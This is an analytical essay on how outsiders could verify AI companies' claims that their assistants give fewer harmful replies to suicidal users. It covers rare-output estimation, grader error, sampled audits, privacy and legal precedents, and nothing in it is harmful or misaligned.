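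Testers can search for messages that cause failures and reweight the results to estimate how often failures occur, but only if they know how likely each message was before the search. A model can calculate the probability of its own replies, but nobody can calculate the probability of messages from a billion users, so researchers have to specify an artificial distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) did this for small models and single-token outputs. Searching for inputs and reweighting them outperformed extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both outperformed random sampling.

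In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches for inputs that produce the rarest outputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. Another method, based on the model's internal activity, avoids this but tends to overestimate. They argue that someone auditing for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the overestimate. An estimate of zero is especially misleading in a before-and-after comparison, because if the search works on the old model but fails on the new one, the company will report a 100% reduction.

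### No public reduction yet

Nobody appears to have used these methods to support a public claim that a deployed assistant now fails less often. The reductions that OpenAI and Anthropic have published come from grading real, replayed or test conversations. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied Claude models, and RareTrap's tests included GPT-5.4, but neither paper compares a model before and after a safety update.

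A company has the model weights and the real messages, so it could take a random sample of sensitive messages, try to estimate the probability that the old and new models would fail on each one, and compare the two averages. This would reveal rare bad replies that replaying each message once would probably miss, but not failures on kinds of message absent from the sample.

The estimates would have to be much more accurate than the best in *PosteriorBench*. If each average could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, a true 65% reduction could look like anything from a 98% reduction to a more than fivefold increase. The company would also have to extend the method to long conversations, because Angell and colleagues tested only single messages. They suggest using a simulated user for longer exchanges, but the estimate would then depend on how realistically that user behaves.

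## What independent verification would require

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm or refute its claim that bad replies about suicide fell by 65% in production traffic. Only the company has the conversations, so claims about production traffic rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says this is still true of all AI safety claims, which goes a little too far, because anyone can test a public model.

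### What a company could publish

The cheapest improvement is a fuller announcement. At a minimum, a claim like OpenAI's should come with:

- The unit and both counts, for example 100 bad replies to 1,000 sensitive messages before the update and 35 to 1,000 after it.
- The share of all messages that were sensitive in each period.
- The dates, the exact model versions, and any change to the router, system prompt or other safeguards between them.
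- How the company found the sensitive messages, and which accounts, languages and types of chat it left out.
- The taxonomy, with a separate count of the most dangerous replies.
- The grader's sensitivity and specificity on each model's replies, and the number of human labels behind them.
- A confidence interval that allows for grader errors and for several failures from one person.
- Every other comparison the company made for the same update, including those that showed no improvement.

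None of these items reveals what any user wrote, and together they would let readers catch arithmetic mistakes, reductions based on a handful of failures, and denominators padded with harmless messages. For example, readers can calculate an interval of 49% to 76% from the counts in the first item. But they would still have to trust those counts, because a company that had labelled its replies badly could fill in the whole list and look just as careful as one that had labelled them well.

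Publishing the grader's full prompt lets outsiders test the grader on their own conversations. They could write 200 replies that give a hotline number and then help with a farewell note. If the grader passes 120 of them, the published failure rate probably leaves out most failures of that type.

The grader's measured error rates depend on which replies are used to measure them. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine governments and the EU), recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Anthropic similarly advises people who build evaluations to calibrate graders against expert labels and report the agreement. But if the company picks the sample, outsiders can't tell whether it is representative or mostly contains blatant cases that any grader would catch.

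### Letting an auditor choose the conversations

An auditor who regrades real replies can detect a lenient grader or a definition that changed between the two periods. However, the auditor, rather than the company, has to choose the replies. Among 500 of the improved model's replies to sensitive messages, 17 or 18 would be failures. If the company removed ten of these failures before handing over the rest, the measured failure rate would fall by more than half, and the auditor could not detect the removal from the remaining 490 replies.

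A simple procedure prevents this. The company lists an ID for every message in both periods and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody edits the list. After receiving the hash, the auditor draws IDs at random, and the company has to produce those conversations.

The list could still be incomplete. The company might have left out banned accounts or chats that don't save a history. If it listed only messages its filter had flagged, the auditor would never see the ones the filter missed.

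To find these gaps, the auditor needs to query the full logs. The auditor's code can run on the company's machines, in a secure setting that releases only totals. It could compare the list with server records of how many replies the assistant sent, count the excluded accounts, and search the unflagged messages with a different filter. It could also repeat the company's comparison for other dates. If the company found a 65% reduction between two particular weeks, but most other pairs of weeks show about 30%, the 65% figure is mostly due to luck or selection.

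An auditor who examines a company's logs may still be unable to tell whether they were falsified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An auditor can exclude significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

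Registering a forecast before release requires no more access, but it prevents a company from choosing its best result afterwards. Suppose an update has no effect, and each comparison uses two samples averaging 20 failures each. A single comparison will show a reduction of 40% or more about 6% of the time, and the best of ten will show one nearly half the time. The company would file the prediction, sample size and grader version with a third party, then publish the outcome whatever it was. Errors that affect the forecast and the outcome equally, such as the grader's, would remain, so somebody would still have to regrade the replies.

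### An audit with sample sizes

Suppose an assistant handles a billion messages a week and a company claims that an update cut bad replies by 65%. As in the running example, 0.05% of messages are sensitive, and the conditional failure rate fell from 10% to 3.5%. The company's filter flags one message in 1,000 and catches 90% of the sensitive ones, so 45% of flagged messages are sensitive. The company randomly assigned users to the old or new model for two weeks.

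| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages that the auditor draws at random | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Sensitive messages among them | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Bad replies to those | about 100 | about 35 |
| Unflagged messages that the auditor's own filter searches | 1 million | 1 million |
| Messages from that search that people read | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sensitive messages that they find | about 40 | about 40 |

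Three clinicians judge all 2,000 replies to sensitive messages from the flagged samples, in mixed order and without knowing which model wrote each one. Three are much better than one here. If each independently misses 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable replies, a single clinician would measure a reduction of 41%, but a majority vote would measure about 60%. (The improvement would be smaller if they tended to make the same mistakes.)

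The auditor should decide in advance what result would count against the company. One reasonable rule is to reject the claim if the 95% interval excludes 65%. Under that rule, this audit would lead to rejection more than nine times in ten if the true reduction were 40%, but only 57% of the time if it were 50%. Detecting the smaller exaggeration nine times in ten would take about 2,300 sensitive messages per model.

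The auditor searches unflagged messages to test the company's filter, and finds 4 sensitive ones for every 100,000 searched. The company's filter catches 45 for every 100,000 messages of traffic, so it catches at most about 92% of the sensitive ones. The true figure is lower (90% here) because the auditor's filter also misses some. Forty missed messages would produce only about four bad replies from the old model and one or two from the new one, too few to show whether the update helped those users. Even if it didn't help them at all, the overall reduction would still be about 59%.

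The auditor can also run the company's grader on the 2,000 replies that the clinicians judged. If the grader catches 90 of the old model's 100 failures and 28 of the new model's 35, its sensitivity is between 83% and 94% for the old model and between 64% and 90% for the new one. These intervals overlap, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the grader had become less sensitive. This uncertainty would be a good reason to base the verdict on the clinicians' labels.

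This audit is too small to estimate precisely how much the update reduced the most dangerous replies. If they made up 15 of the 100 failures before the update and 5 of the 35 after it, the interval for their reduction would run from 8% to 88%. With four times as many conversations, it would run from 45% to 80%.

At three minutes per judgment, the clinicians would need 300 hours. Finding the sensitive messages would first require reading all 8,400 in the samples, which would take another 140 hours at a minute each. At an assumed $200 an hour, the total is $88,000, excluding the cost of lawyers, engineers and the secure setting.

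If the models ran at different times, the auditor could draw the same kinds of samples from both periods. The audit would then test whether bad replies became rarer, but not whether the update caused the decline.

### Privacy, lawsuits, cost and gaming

Privacy is the most serious objection. The auditor's readers would see fewer than one in 200,000 of all messages from those two weeks, but about one in 450 of the flagged messages, many of which come from people describing the worst moments of their lives. Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity when someone describes their family, job and illness. Some people might stop confiding in the assistant if they knew a stranger could read the conversation.

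The auditor can reduce the risk by keeping every conversation on the company's machines, binding the readers to confidentiality and taking away only counts and labels. Clinicians have read flagged conversations with Ash, so outsiders wouldn't be the first people to do this work. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to validate another model. The readers also need a procedure for recent messages from someone who may still be in danger. Users would always lose some privacy in an audit like this, but I think a sample of a few thousand conversations is easier to defend than open-ended access.

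A federal court has already ordered a much larger disclosure. In the copyright litigation brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, it required OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, over the company's privacy objections.

That case also illustrates the legal risk. A company that documents 100 bad replies to suicidal users has created evidence for their families' lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, legal protections for good-faith auditing that apply only if auditors follow established practices, and say these must not create a gap in liability. A sensible version would protect the auditor from retaliation and perhaps stop courts from treating the decision to measure as an admission of fault, but it should still allow injured users to sue.

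A company the size of OpenAI could easily pay for the labour in the worked audit, but a small developer might struggle to. Who pays also affects independence, because an auditor that depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the leading AI companies would pay into. Auditors would then have less reason to write favourable reports to win their next contract, as long as the companies don't control who gets the money.

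Companies may also argue against publishing a grader because other developers can then train their models to satisfy it without making them safer. But the company that wrote the grader can already do this, so secrecy doesn't prevent gaming by the company whose claim outsiders want to check. In an article summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details that would help misuse or contaminate the test. For this audit, the company could publish its grader while the auditor kept the clinicians' labels private and drew new conversations each time, which a model could not have memorised.

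### What outside evaluators can see now

Transluce's mental health evaluation is the closest existing example of independent verification. Transluce released its transcripts, more than a million judging results, and a template of the agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other evaluators can use the template to negotiate, and readers can use it to check what the companies were allowed to restrict. The data are enough to check Transluce's findings about simulated users, but not a failure rate in production, because the companies didn't share their users' conversations.

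Transluce also published a disclosure under AEF-1, a December 2025 standard and checklist for independent evaluations. In it, Transluce reports on its own independence, including conflicts of interest and whether the company controlled the evaluator. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to its own *Governance* page.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises those rules for asking whether evaluation staff work for the company now, but not whether they did so recently or are discussing a job there. For example, one coauthor of Transluce's mental health report had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models in the report. There is little sign that this tie softened the findings, since GPT-4o was among the models that most often reinforced delusions,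 but readers shouldn't need an unfavourable result to trust a report. Asking about ties from the past few years, as many scientific journals do, would be an easy fix.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive customer data. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed it in September 2026. The exception is understandable, but evaluators would need those data to verify a claim about how an assistant replies to suicidal users.

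OpenAI named four organisations for its first embedded assessments that November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine several models, some of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, and transcripts from training and evaluation runs. The listed access doesn't include user conversations, and the assessment covers behaviour such as deception, not mental health. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information.

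Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It says the access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that promise.

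Assessors may also have to wait before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems they find first. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a disputed failure rate. A long delay would let the company release another model and call the result outdated.

Published guidance doesn't yet cover this kind of claim well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) deals with what models can do, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. A footnote leaves open how third parties should evaluate a model's propensity to behave in a certain way, such as how often it gives bad replies in production. The International Network also excludes propensity evaluations from its guide.

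Parts of OpenAI's advice would still help. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, describe the exact system and its safeguards, and explain how they looked for effects that could distort the result. OpenAI's own claim of a 65% reduction would be much easier to assess if its announcement had included this information.

Brundage and colleagues come closer to what is needed, because they include the facilitation of self-harm among the risks auditors should examine. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. An audit of the October update, for example, would lapse when OpenAI replaced the model or changed the router.

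### Audits of social media companies

Social media companies have let auditors examine their prevalence figures more closely than AI companies have. In August 2020 Meta promised an independent audit of the metrics in its content enforcement reports, and 21 months later it published the results of an audit by the accounting firm EY. Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* describes how EY was given access to the data and to dozens of employees, and how it questioned staff, inspected Meta's systems and recalculated figures.

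In an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY concluded that Meta had calculated its metrics for the last quarter of 2021 according to its stated criteria and that the metrics were fairly stated in all material respects. They included estimates that content breaking the suicide and self-injury rules accounted for at most 0.05% of views on Facebook and at most 0.05% on Instagram.

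But EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's rules or how its reviewers labelled content. A similar audit of OpenAI's claim could confirm that a grader flagged 100 replies before the update and 35 after it, without anyone checking whether those replies were bad or whether the grader missed others.

Reviewers' labels can substantially change measured prevalence. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes a later Meta report in which measured prevalence rose for several kinds of content. Meta attributed the rise largely to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked. An audit that checked only the calculation could have approved the figures both before and after those changes. Labelling may soon raise new questions, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI tools will help measure prevalence in its next reports.

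Sarang wrote that "no company should grade its own homework", but Meta's reviewers still made the assessments, and EY checked the calculations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. An audit like EY's carries that risk if a company advertises it as proof that users are safer.

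The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo annual audits. The companies pay the auditors, but the Act forbids fees that depend on the result and restricts other business between them. Auditors check compliance with each legal duty, including the duty to assess risks to users' mental wellbeing. These audits are broader than EY's work for Meta, but an auditor can find that a company assessed its risks properly without estimating how often harm occurs. The Act's data access rules may be more useful here, because they let approved researchers request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks, in a secure setting if necessary.

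ChatGPT comes under these rules only if the European Commission designates it. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025, and the Commission was then assessing whether to designate it. A designation that covered only search might leave out conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web, including many with people in crisis.

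### What US law requires

No general US rule requires an AI company to have its failure rates audited. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessments of their safeguards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules. Without such rules, though, two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

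California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, creates a narrower duty. From July 2027, operators must give the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on how many times they referred users to crisis services and on their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law defines companion chatbots broadly enough that it may cover ChatGPT.

The state cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of referrals alone. If an operator reports 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, it may have become better at recognising danger, gained more users or started showing hotline numbers to people who didn't need them. To interpret the change, the state would also need the number of sensitive conversations and the number in which the assistant should have made a referral but didn't.

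Advertising law applies more directly to percentage claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products before making them. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of evidence, the company must have at least that much.

The FTC applied this rule to an AI product in 2025, when it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general content. Workado had trained the model mainly on academic writing, and the advertised accuracy didn't hold for the material customers actually used.

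A company's announcement that its assistant gives 65% fewer bad replies could fall under the same rule if it helps to promote the product, though the company might argue that it was publishing research. The FTC can demand to see the company's evidence, but the rule doesn't require the company to show it to the public.

Lawsuits may bring more of that evidence into the open. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. If the cases proceed, the states can ask the courts to order OpenAI to hand over its sampling methods, grader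 errors and failure counts. But much of that material could remain under seal, and a settlement could end the cases before anyone examines it in public.
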